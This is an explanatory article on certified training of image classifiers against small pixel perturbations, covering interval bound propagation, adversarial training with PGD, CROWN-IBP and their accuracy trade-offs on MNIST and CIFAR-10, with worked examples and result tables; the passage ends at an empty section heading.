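# Certified adversarial training with interval bound propagation and the problem of over-regularisation

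## What does it mean for a classifier to be certifiably robust?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The classifier is robust at a picture if it classifies the picture correctly and would still do so after any small change to the pixels. It is certifiably robust there if an algorithm can prove this. Certified training is the family of methods that train neural networks with the aim of making them certifiably robust. So far, certifiably robust networks have classified unaltered pictures less accurately than other networks, and much of the research in the field aims to reduce this gap in accuracy.

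### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

Proof of robustness is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by shifting the pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. They explain that tiny shifts add up. Suppose a unit in a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has $n = 3{,}072$ values, so shifting each by 2/255, which nobody would notice, can raise the sum by about $24m$.

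To prove anything, one first has to fix which changes count as small. The usual choice is the perturbation set

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every pixel value } i\}.$$

Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ norm measures a change by its largest single entry. Geometrically, it is a box centred on the original picture $x$. Image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and training software rescales these to the range from 0 to 1. A radius of $\epsilon = 2/255$ therefore lets every value rise or fall by at most two levels, and $\epsilon = 8/255$ by at most eight, about 3% of the range. Even at the smaller radius, most values can take five levels, so a 32 × 32 colour image has up to $5^{3072}$ neighbours, a number with more than 2,000 digits and far too many to test one by one.

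For handwritten digits, researchers allow far larger changes, up to $\epsilon = 0.3$, or 76 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues justified radii about this large by noting that these images are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them after the change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out a natural limit in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which is that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

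The set of allowed perturbations is a convention, and a proof covers only the perturbations in that set. A change of lighting, for example, can move most pixels by more than $\epsilon$. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, found that robust training helped against blur and noise, but that changes of brightness and contrast hurt robustly trained networks more than ordinary ones.

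### Margins and the worst-case loss

Let $f(x)_i$ be the score of class $i$ and $y$ the correct class. The margin over class $i$ is

$$m_i(x) = f(x)_y - f(x)_i .$$

A prediction is correct when every margin is positive, and the classifier is robust at $x$ when every margin stays positive at every point of $B_\epsilon(x)$. Checking robustness therefore means finding the smallest margin anywhere in the box and testing whether it is positive.

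Training needs a quantity that varies smoothly, and the standard one is the cross-entropy loss. Written in margins it is

$$L = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-m_i}\Bigr).$$

With only two classes, a margin of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05, a margin of 0 gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a margin of −3 gives about 3.05. The loss falls whenever any margin grows, so a guaranteed minimum for each margin gives a guaranteed maximum for the loss. All certified training relies on this fact. A loss below $\ln 2$ also means that every margin is positive, so proving that the loss stays below $\ln 2$ throughout the box proves that the classifier is robust at that picture.

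Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues proposed to minimise the average of the highest loss in each picture's perturbation set instead:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L\bigl(f_\theta(x'), y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss over the allowed perturbations. If it is small enough, no attack using those perturbations can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

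Nobody knows how to compute this maximum efficiently. The networks alternate weighted sums with ReLU units, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we knew which of the two cases applied to each ReLU, the network would be a linear function, and finding its smallest margin would be a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But a ReLU can switch from one case to the other inside the box, and $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Their own solver worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow about $10^{90}$ combinations, because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. Training would require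 solving such a problem for every picture at every pass through the data, on far larger networks, so in practice it uses a bound on the worst-case loss instead.

### Bounding the loss from below and from above

Any single point of the perturbation set gives a lower bound, since the loss there cannot exceed the highest loss in the set. An attack is a search for a point where the loss is high. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ this was enough to drive a shallow classifier of handwritten digits to an error rate of 99.9%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of size $\eta$ from a random starting point,

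$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\bigl(x^t + \eta \,\operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\bigr),$$

where the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the nearest end of it. Adversarial training runs such an attack on each training picture and updates the weights on the altered picture. The loss at the point the attack finds is the adversarial loss.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with $\epsilon = 8/255$. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. The network was the same each time, so the first two figures under attack overstated its robustness, and the third may too. In defence of PGD, the researchers restarted it from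 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The restarts are good evidence about what gradient searches find, but they cannot exclude an isolated point of much higher loss, as the researchers acknowledged.

An upper bound comes from a relaxation. The outputs that a network can produce over the whole box form an irregular shape; a relaxation encloses it in a simpler shape, from which one can compute a guaranteed minimum $\underline{m}_i$ for each margin. The cheapest relaxation in common use is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network. With the guaranteed minima in place of the margins, the cross-entropy can never lie below the worst-case loss. If $x_{\text{adv}}$ is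 the point an attack returns, then

$$L\bigl(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}), y\bigr) \ \le \ \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L\bigl(f_\theta(x'), y\bigr) \ \le \ \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Bigr).$$

Certified training, in its original form, minimises the right-hand side.

Reducing the left-hand side guarantees nothing, because the worst-case loss can stay high at points the attack did not search. Reducing the right-hand side does limit the worst-case loss, but it also forces the network to tighten the bound, which may have little to do with its actual robustness. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) describe this as a problem of regularisation, meaning constraint on what the network can learn. They say adversarial training regularises too little for proofs to succeed, while training on bounds for the whole box regularises so much that accuracy suffers.

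### Verifiers and the networks that defeat them

After training, a separate program called a verifier checks each test picture. An incomplete verifier computes only one relaxation. It is fast and sound, meaning that it never certifies a picture at which the network can fail. If its guaranteed minimum for some margin is negative, the case stays undecided, because the network may fail there or the bound may just be loose. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that is robust, with a smallest true margin of 0.3, but for which interval bounds guarantee only −0.6.

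A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every case with either a proof or an adversarial example. Reluplex is one; others use mixed-integer programming or branch-and-bound, which splits an undecided problem into easier ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports two classifiers for which the solver decided every test image at every radius tried. But the worst-case running time is exponential, so researchers impose a time limit, and on larger networks complete verifiers leave some cases undecided too. Verifiers are much better than in 2017, yet *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still describes hard instances as often infeasible within a reasonable budget.

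Relaxations fit adversarially trained networks particularly poorly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found certified error bounds far above the error that attacks and exact solvers could demonstrate, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The bounds were much closer to the true error for networks trained with a relaxation.

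Unstable ReLUs, whose input bounds include both negative and positive values, make exact search harder because the verifier may have to consider both cases. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, remark that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which require branching, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all require it. Their adversarially trained MNIST network classified 99.17% of test pictures correctly, but an exact verifier given an hour for each of the first 100 pictures could prove robustness at $\epsilon = 0.1$ for only 19. When they penalised the size of the weights during training and then deleted very small weights, the verifier succeeded on 89.13% of pictures with two minutes each, and clean accuracy fell only to 98.99%. This suggests that a network can resist attacks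 and still be needlessly hard to verify, although the comparison is between different networks and does not prove that the original was robust on the pictures where verification failed.

Certified training makes a network easier to certify by reducing the number of ReLUs that switch on or off when the input is perturbed. Mao and colleagues sampled points around MNIST images and counted these ReLUs. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many as one trained with EDAC, a refinement of PGD training.

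A certificate from any of these verifiers is deterministic, meaning that it covers every point of the perturbation set. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, gives a certificate that holds only with high probability. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that smoothing works best for perturbations measured by their Euclidean length.

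### Three accuracies and the usual test bed

Results in this field come as three percentages of a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed pictures that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specific attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved correct classification over the whole perturbation set. Their order is fixed:

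$$\text{certified} \ \le \ \text{adversarial} \ \le \ \text{clean}.$$

Adversarial accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because a picture that the network gets wrong without any perturbation also counts as a failure under attack, and certified accuracy is at most adversarial accuracy, since a proof for the whole box covers any point an attack might find. The share of pictures on which the network is robust lies between certified and adversarial accuracy, so a wide gap between the two leaves that share uncertain.

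Most comparisons use three image datasets: MNIST with $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 with 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs, with 1/255. The usual network is CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers and more than ten million parameters. These datasets and the network are small by the standards of computer vision because proving robustness takes so much computation. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best earlier certified accuracy on the much larger ImageNet dataset was 9.54%, at $\epsilon = 1/255$ and on downscaled images, whereas adversarial accuracy had reached 57.70% at a radius four times as large.

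Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 both ways. For comparison, the same network reaches 91.27% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Certified (IBP) | 2/255 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| Certified (IBP) | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

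The zeros mean that the verifier certified none of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. This is a small sample, and it shows only what can be proved in that time; strong attacks still failed on 72.41% of pictures at the smaller radius. For the IBP-trained network at 2/255, proofs and attacks together settle all but about 11 pictures in 10,000. But its clean accuracy is 21 percentage points lower than that of the adversarially trained network. At 8/255 the gap is 30 points, although the two networks do almost equally well under attack.

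## How does interval bound propagation turn a guarantee into a training loss?

The IBP loss is the cross-entropy computed from the minimum margins that interval bound propagation guarantees. Every step from the box of allowed pixel values to the loss is simple arithmetic with a gradient, so the software that trains ordinary networks can minimise the loss.

Interval bound propagation comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for checking a computer program on a whole set of inputs at once by tracking a simple shape that contains the set. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, used this technique to train networks. Their approach, known as DiffAI, offered several kinds of shape that balance speed against precision. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for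 Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used only the simplest shape, the box. With a different loss and a careful training schedule, they achieved higher certified accuracy on most of the benchmarks they tried than others had with more precise relaxations.

### Passing a box through the layers

A box has a centre $c$ and a radius $r$, each with one entry per value. At the input, $c$ is the picture and every entry of $r$ is $\epsilon$. A linear layer computes $Wz + b$, and the box around its outputs has

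$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. To see where the second rule comes from, suppose input $i$ moves away from its centre by $d_i$, which can be at most $r_i$ in either direction. The output then moves by $\sum_i w_i d_i$. This sum is largest when every $d_i$ is as big as possible and has the same sign as its weight, which gives $\sum_i |w_i|\, r_i$. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why adversarial examples exist. Convolutions are linear too, so the rule covers them.

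A ReLU never gives a smaller output for a larger input. One can therefore apply it to the lower bound $l = c - r$ and the upper bound $u = c + r$ separately:

$$[\,l, u\,] \ \to\ [\max(0, l),\ \max(0, u)].$$

A ReLU leaves the range [0.3, 1.1] unchanged and shrinks [−0.5, −0.1] to the single value 0. An unstable ReLU with the input range [−0.2, 0.4] outputs [0, 0.4]. Any other activation function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid, can also be applied directly to the lower and upper bounds. Gowal and colleagues convert back to centre and radius before each linear layer because that form needs two matrix multiplications instead of four.

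No allowed perturbation can push a neuron outside the range computed this way. After the first linear layer, each range is also exact, meaning some allowed perturbation reaches each end. In later layers, the ranges are usually too wide.

### From the last box to the loss

The simplest way to bound a margin is to take the lowest possible score of the correct class and subtract the highest possible score of the other class. Gowal and colleagues found a tighter way, which is to subtract first and bound afterwards. If $W_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and the constant that produce the score of class $i$ from the last hidden layer, the margin over class $i$ is also a linear function of that layer, with weights $W_y - W_i$. The linear rule then gives

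$$\underline{m}_i = (W_y - W_i)\,c + b_y - b_i - |W_y - W_i|\,r .$$

Suppose two hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the ranges [0.9, 1.7] and [0.3, 1.1], the correct class has the score $h_1 + h_2$, and the other class has the score $2h_2$. Bounding the scores separately gives a minimum of 1.2 for the correct class and a maximum of 2.2 for the other, so the margin is at least −1.0. Subtracting the scores before bounding gives $h_1 - h_2$, which is at least 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

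Putting these minima into the cross-entropy gives the IBP loss, $L_{\text{IBP}}$. Mirman and colleagues had instead used a softplus penalty. Gowal and colleagues tested both changes on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.4$, with ten training runs per setting, and measured certified accuracy with IBP itself. For their smallest network, median certified accuracy rose from 69.9% with neither change to 75.1% with both. For their largest, it rose from 81.7% to 83.7%, and the cross-entropy accounted for nearly all of that gain.

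Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two extra passes through the network, and IBP roughly doubles training time. On the small MNIST network, one epoch (one pass through the training data) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds, and training with the linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues, a more precise alternative, took two minutes. For CNN7 on CIFAR-10, *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports 30.0 seconds per epoch for ordinary training and 54.8 for IBP.

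Interval bound propagation also accounts for every allowed perturbation, whereas an attack can miss some. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that the network still classified correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts at $\epsilon = 0.1$. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found an image that the network classified as a two.

### A robust network that IBP cannot certify

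The ranges become too wide because the method bounds each neuron separately. A network with two inputs is enough to show this. Let the inputs be $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, and let the network compute

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 .$$

Without any perturbation, $h_1 = 1.3$ and $h_2 = 0.7$, so the clean margin is 0.6.

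For the IBP bound, the input box has centre (1, 0.3) and radius (0.2, 0.2). Both weights into each hidden unit have absolute value 1, so each unit has radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The ranges are [0.9, 1.7] for $h_1$ and [0.3, 1.1] for $h_2$. Both lie above zero, so the ReLUs change nothing. The margin has centre 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and radius 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so its guaranteed minimum is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Because this is negative, IBP cannot certify the network at this input.

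But the network is robust there. Since both ReLUs stay on throughout the box,

$$m = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2 ,$$

and $x_2$ can fall no lower than 0.1, so the margin never drops below 0.2. The two-class loss $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ takes these values:

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 | 0.438 |
| True worst case | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| IBP bound | −0.2 | 0.798 |

The true worst-case loss lies below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the threshold for a proof, and the IBP loss lies above it.

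IBP arrives at −0.2 by combining the lowest value of $h_1$, 0.9, with the highest value of $h_2$, 1.1. The first requires $x_1$ to be 0.8 and the second requires it to be 1.2, so no single input produces both. IBP misses this because, after the first layer, it stores a range for each hidden unit but not the fact that both units depend on the same $x_1$. In the real margin $x_1$ cancels out, but in the bound it contributes 0.2 twice, and this 0.4 is the entire gap between −0.2 and the true minimum of 0.2. The pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ that the network can actually produce form a square rotated by 45 degrees. The IBP box around it has twice the area, and its corners, including (0.9, 1.1), are pairs the network cannot produce.

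Training on the IBP loss closes such gaps by changing the network. Suppose the weight of $x_1$ in both hidden units is $w$, with $w = 1$ in the original network. For the values of $w$ that matter here, the IBP bound on the margin is $0.2 - 0.4w$, so gradient descent can raise it by making $w$ smaller. At $w = 0.4$ the bound is 0.04 and the proof succeeds. The clean margin is still 0.6 and the true worst margin is still 0.2, so the network has become easier to certify at this input but no more robust. The larger weight may have been useful on other inputs.

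### How tight the bounds become

Real networks change in a similar way. Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on 13 points in a plane and compared the IBP box with a dense sample of the network's possible outputs at several stages of training. The box was far too large at first but fitted the outputs much more closely by the end. For full-sized problems, they certified the same trained networks twice, once with IBP alone and once with an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image, using a linear relaxation if the solver ran out of time.

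| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Certified by IBP alone | Certified by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

In three of the four cases, IBP's crude bounds certify nearly every picture that the exact solver does. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, however, IBP misses almost six pictures in a hundred that the solver can prove. The first layer's convolutional filters had also become extremely sparse compared with those of an ordinary network. Gowal and colleagues concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, and therefore recommended larger networks.

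### Why training fails at first

Before training, the bounds are so loose that the IBP loss gives little useful guidance. In ordinary networks, positive and negative weights partly cancel, so a random weighted sum of $n$ inputs grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. Standard ways of choosing the initial weights rely on this and make the weights about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. But the radius rule uses $|W|$, in which nothing cancels. Shi and colleagues calculated what happens to the average width $\Delta_k$ of the ranges in layer $k$:

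$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k] = \frac{n_k}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[|W_k|\bigr]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{k-1}],$$

where $n_k$ is the number of inputs to each neuron, and the 2 appears because a ReLU removes half of the width on average. With Xavier initialisation, a common default, each layer multiplies the width by $\sqrt{n_k}/4$. That is 6 for a layer with 576 inputs per neuron and about 45 for one with 32,768. Multiplying these factors from the second to the sixth layer of CNN7 gives more than 100,000.

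Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, explain the growth geometrically, using the wrapping effect. If a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. If that box is rotated by another 45 degrees and boxed again, the new box has sides twice as long as the original square's, even though the square itself has only turned by 90 degrees and takes up the same space as it did at the start.

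Switching neurons off is also an easy but harmful way to narrow the ranges. A ReLU whose upper bound is at or below zero is inactive and outputs exactly 0 over the whole box, so its range has no width. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training therefore switches off far too many neurons, which wastes capacity and blocks the gradients that training needs. In one version of CNN7 trained at 8/255, 90.6% of the ReLUs were inactive and only 7.4% were always on. A shorter ramp-up made the imbalance worse.

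When Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at the full radius of 0.4 from the start, the best reached 11.35% accuracy, about what a network gets by always answering with the same digit.

### Growing the box gradually

The standard remedy is ramp-up, which starts with $\epsilon = 0$ and raises it slowly to the target. At $\epsilon = 0$, every range is a single number and the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss. As the box grows, training can keep shrinking the ranges before they become too wide. Shi and colleagues suggest viewing ramp-up as a computationally intensive search for good initial weights.

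Gowal and colleagues also blended the two losses,

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}},$$

and lowered $\kappa$ from 1 while they raised $\epsilon$. They tried final values of 0 and 1/2 and kept whichever worked better. In the two-input example, $\kappa = 1/2$ gives a loss of 0.618. The purpose of this term is to preserve clean accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues considered it less important than the ramp-up of $\epsilon$. A follow-up to DiffAI, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), likewise let users combine losses on bounds with losses on ordinary inputs, and trained networks as deep as ResNet-34. Shi and colleagues left $\kappa$ out of their loss, a choice that later tuning experiments have called into question.

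These schedules were long and fragile. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs and raised $\epsilon$ during half of the 100,000 training steps. With 350 epochs and smaller batches, certified accuracy at 8/255 was about 28% instead of 32%. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ two and a half times as fast on MNIST, IBP training failed to converge. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it stalled even with the original schedule. The network soon classified about 80% of clean pictures correctly, but for more than 100 epochs IBP could not certify any of them.

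### Controlling the width directly

Morawiecki and colleagues noticed that the ranges in the hidden layers shrank whenever IBP training succeeded and stayed wide when it failed. They added a penalty on the width of every layer's ranges to the blended loss:

$$\sum_k \lVert u_k - l_k \rVert^2 .$$

Both failed runs then succeeded. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised certified accuracy after 100 epochs by more than 20 percentage points. After full training, the two methods performed about equally well, so the main benefit was speed and reliability.

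Shi and colleagues made three changes to shorten the ramp-up. One was to draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n_k$, which makes the growth factor in their formula exactly 1.

They put BatchNorm after every layer, including the hidden fully connected layer, where earlier work had omitted it. BatchNorm shifts and rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over a batch of (here unperturbed) images. The shift moves the ranges towards zero, so fewer of them are entirely negative. With BatchNorm, the share of inactive ReLUs in CNN7 fell from 90.6% to 75.9%, and the share that were always active rose from 7.4% to 21.3%.

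"Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup" adds two penalties to the loss during ramp-up and fades them out as $\epsilon$ approaches its target. The first applies when the average width of the bounds in a layer exceeds twice the width of the input box. The second applies when the active neurons contribute more than twice as much, or less than half as much, as the inactive ones to a layer's mean or variance.

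To find out which changes mattered, they trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 160 epochs, five times for each combination. The averages were:

| BatchNorm | New initial weights | Penalties | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Convolutional layers only | No | No | 42.79% | 30.79% |
| Every layer | No | No | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| Every layer | Yes | No | 45.41% | 32.37% |
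| Every layer | No | Yes | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| Every layer | Yes | Yes | 48.28% | 34.42% |

The largest single gain came from adding BatchNorm to one fully connected layer. The new initial weights, which follow most directly from the theory, improved the result only when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that small initial weights reduce the variation in the network's outputs, which hurts early on, when $\epsilon$ is tiny and training is still close to ordinary training. The analysis behind the weights also ignores BatchNorm, which rescales every layer anyway. The new weights helped more in a ResNeXt, a deeper network in which the widths explode more severely.

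The complete method trained CNN7 in about 2.6 hours on one graphics card. Shi and colleagues estimate that the best earlier methods needed 20 to 60 times as much computation.

### Training at a larger radius than the test

With ramp-up, a network spends much of its training on boxes smaller than the one used at test time. In the 160-epoch schedule of Shi and colleagues, $\epsilon$ reaches its target only after 81 epochs. If the target is also small, the network can overfit, keeping its margins positive around the training images but doing worse around new ones.

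The usual fix is to raise $\epsilon$ beyond the test radius during training. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested each at many radii. The highest certified accuracy at 0.1 came from a network trained at 0.2, and the highest at both 0.2 and 0.3 came from one trained at 0.4. Shi and colleagues did the same on MNIST, with the stated aim of reducing overfitting. Earlier researchers had trained at 1.1 times the test radius on CIFAR-10, but Shi and colleagues found that this made little difference and dropped it. The benefit on MNIST does not establish that ramp-up causes the overfitting, since MNIST at a small radius is easy enough that a large network could overfit under any schedule.

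### What IBP achieved by 2021

These are the early results of IBP training on CIFAR-10:

| Results | $\epsilon$ | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 2/255 | 70.16% | 50.02% |
| Shi and colleagues | 2/255 | 66.84% | 52.85% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 8/255 | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| Shi and colleagues | 8/255 | 48.94% | 34.97% |

The comparison understates the progress in certified accuracy because Gowal and colleagues used the exact solver, while Shi and colleagues certified with IBP alone. However, the last row is the best of five runs, which averaged 48.28% and 34.42%. The newer networks had lower clean accuracy in both cases.

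At 8/255, IBP was clearly ahead of the linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues, which had reached only 21.78% certified accuracy. It had no clear lead at 2/255, where Wong and colleagues had already reported 68.28% clean and 53.89% certified accuracy with a different network, and a variant of CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter linear bounds to IBP, reached 56.39% certified accuracy. IBP's advantage in scale was clearer. Gowal and colleagues used it to train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The network reached 6.13% certified accuracy at 1/255, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. But its clean accuracy was only 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for the same network with ordinary training.

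Later tuning improved IBP's results mainly at the small radius. At 2/255, the IBP networks that Mao and colleagues trained for their 2024 benchmark had about three percentage points more certified accuracy than those of 2021, partly because the verifier was more precise. At 8/255, the results were almost the same as in 2021.

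## Why do loose bounds often train better than tight ones?

Training on a looser relaxation often gives a better network, even though a tighter one certifies more pictures when the network is fixed. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared IBP with several tighter relaxations, including CROWN. For an ordinary MNIST network, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius was 0.73 for IBP and 3.36 for CROWN. They then trained the same architecture on each bound and tested it at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Certified accuracy was 86.8% after training with IBP and 70.2% after training with CROWN.

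### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Where IBP keeps only a range for each neuron, a linear relaxation also keeps a formula that links the neuron to the layer before. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, used one to train networks. A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the box is already linear and needs no approximation. For an unstable ReLU whose input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, they use two parallel lines:

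$$\lambda z \ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \lambda (z - l), \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}.$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, and the lower line passes through the origin.

Backsubstitution bounds a margin by first writing it as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. It then replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line, which gives a linear formula in the layer before. It repeats this step until only pixel values remain. The formula's minimum over the box is then easy to find by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range lowers the result.

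Take the two-input network from the previous section, $m = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, again with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, but now with $x_1 = 0.5$. The first ReLU has the input range [0.4, 1.2] and is always on. The second has the range [−0.2, 0.6], so it is unstable and $\lambda = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. Its upper line gives

$$m \ \ge\ (x_1 + x_2) - 0.75\,(x_1 - x_2 + 0.2) \ =\ 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.15 .$$

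Most of $x_1$ now cancels in this lower bound, as it does in the real network. At the worst corner, $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the bound equals 0.1, which proves robustness. IBP guarantees only 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, while the true minimum is 0.2.

This method is slow. The lines around a ReLU depend on its input range, so one has to run backsubstitution for every neuron in every layer as though it were an output. For a network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, this takes roughly $Ln$ times as long as an ordinary pass. CROWN (also published as DeepPoly) has the same problem. It uses the same upper line but takes either 0 or $z$ as the lower one, whichever leaves less area between the lines.

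### CROWN-IBP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, reduced the computation by using linear bounds only for the margins. Their method, CROWN-IBP, first runs IBP forward to get a range for every hidden neuron. It then uses these ranges to place the lines around each unstable ReLU, and backsubstitutes from the margins to the pixels. This requires one backsubstitution per class, ten for CIFAR-10, instead of one per neuron.

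The loss uses a mixture of the two guaranteed minima,

$$\underline{m} = (1 - \beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}},$$

which is itself a valid minimum because both parts are. Zhang and colleagues usually lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up, so the tight bound steadied early training and the final loss was the IBP loss. The one exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they kept $\beta = 1$ throughout. These are the CIFAR-10 results with the highest certified accuracy for each method:

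| Training | $\epsilon$ | Final $\beta$ | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | – | 60.78% | 44.81% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 1 | 71.52% | 53.97% |
| IBP | 8/255 | – | 41.57% | 29.19% |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 0 | 45.98% | 33.06% |

CROWN-IBP outperformed IBP at both radii, but it used the tighter bound through the end of training only at 2/255. Shi and colleagues later got better results at 8/255 with IBP alone.

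Zhang and colleagues conjectured that linear relaxations constrain a network too much at large radii. In a small MNIST network trained with such a relaxation, the second-layer weights stopped growing and then shrank slightly as $\epsilon$ rose towards 0.3, whereas with CROWN-IBP they kept growing. These observations do not explain why gradient descent produced those networks.

### Better weights that training does not find

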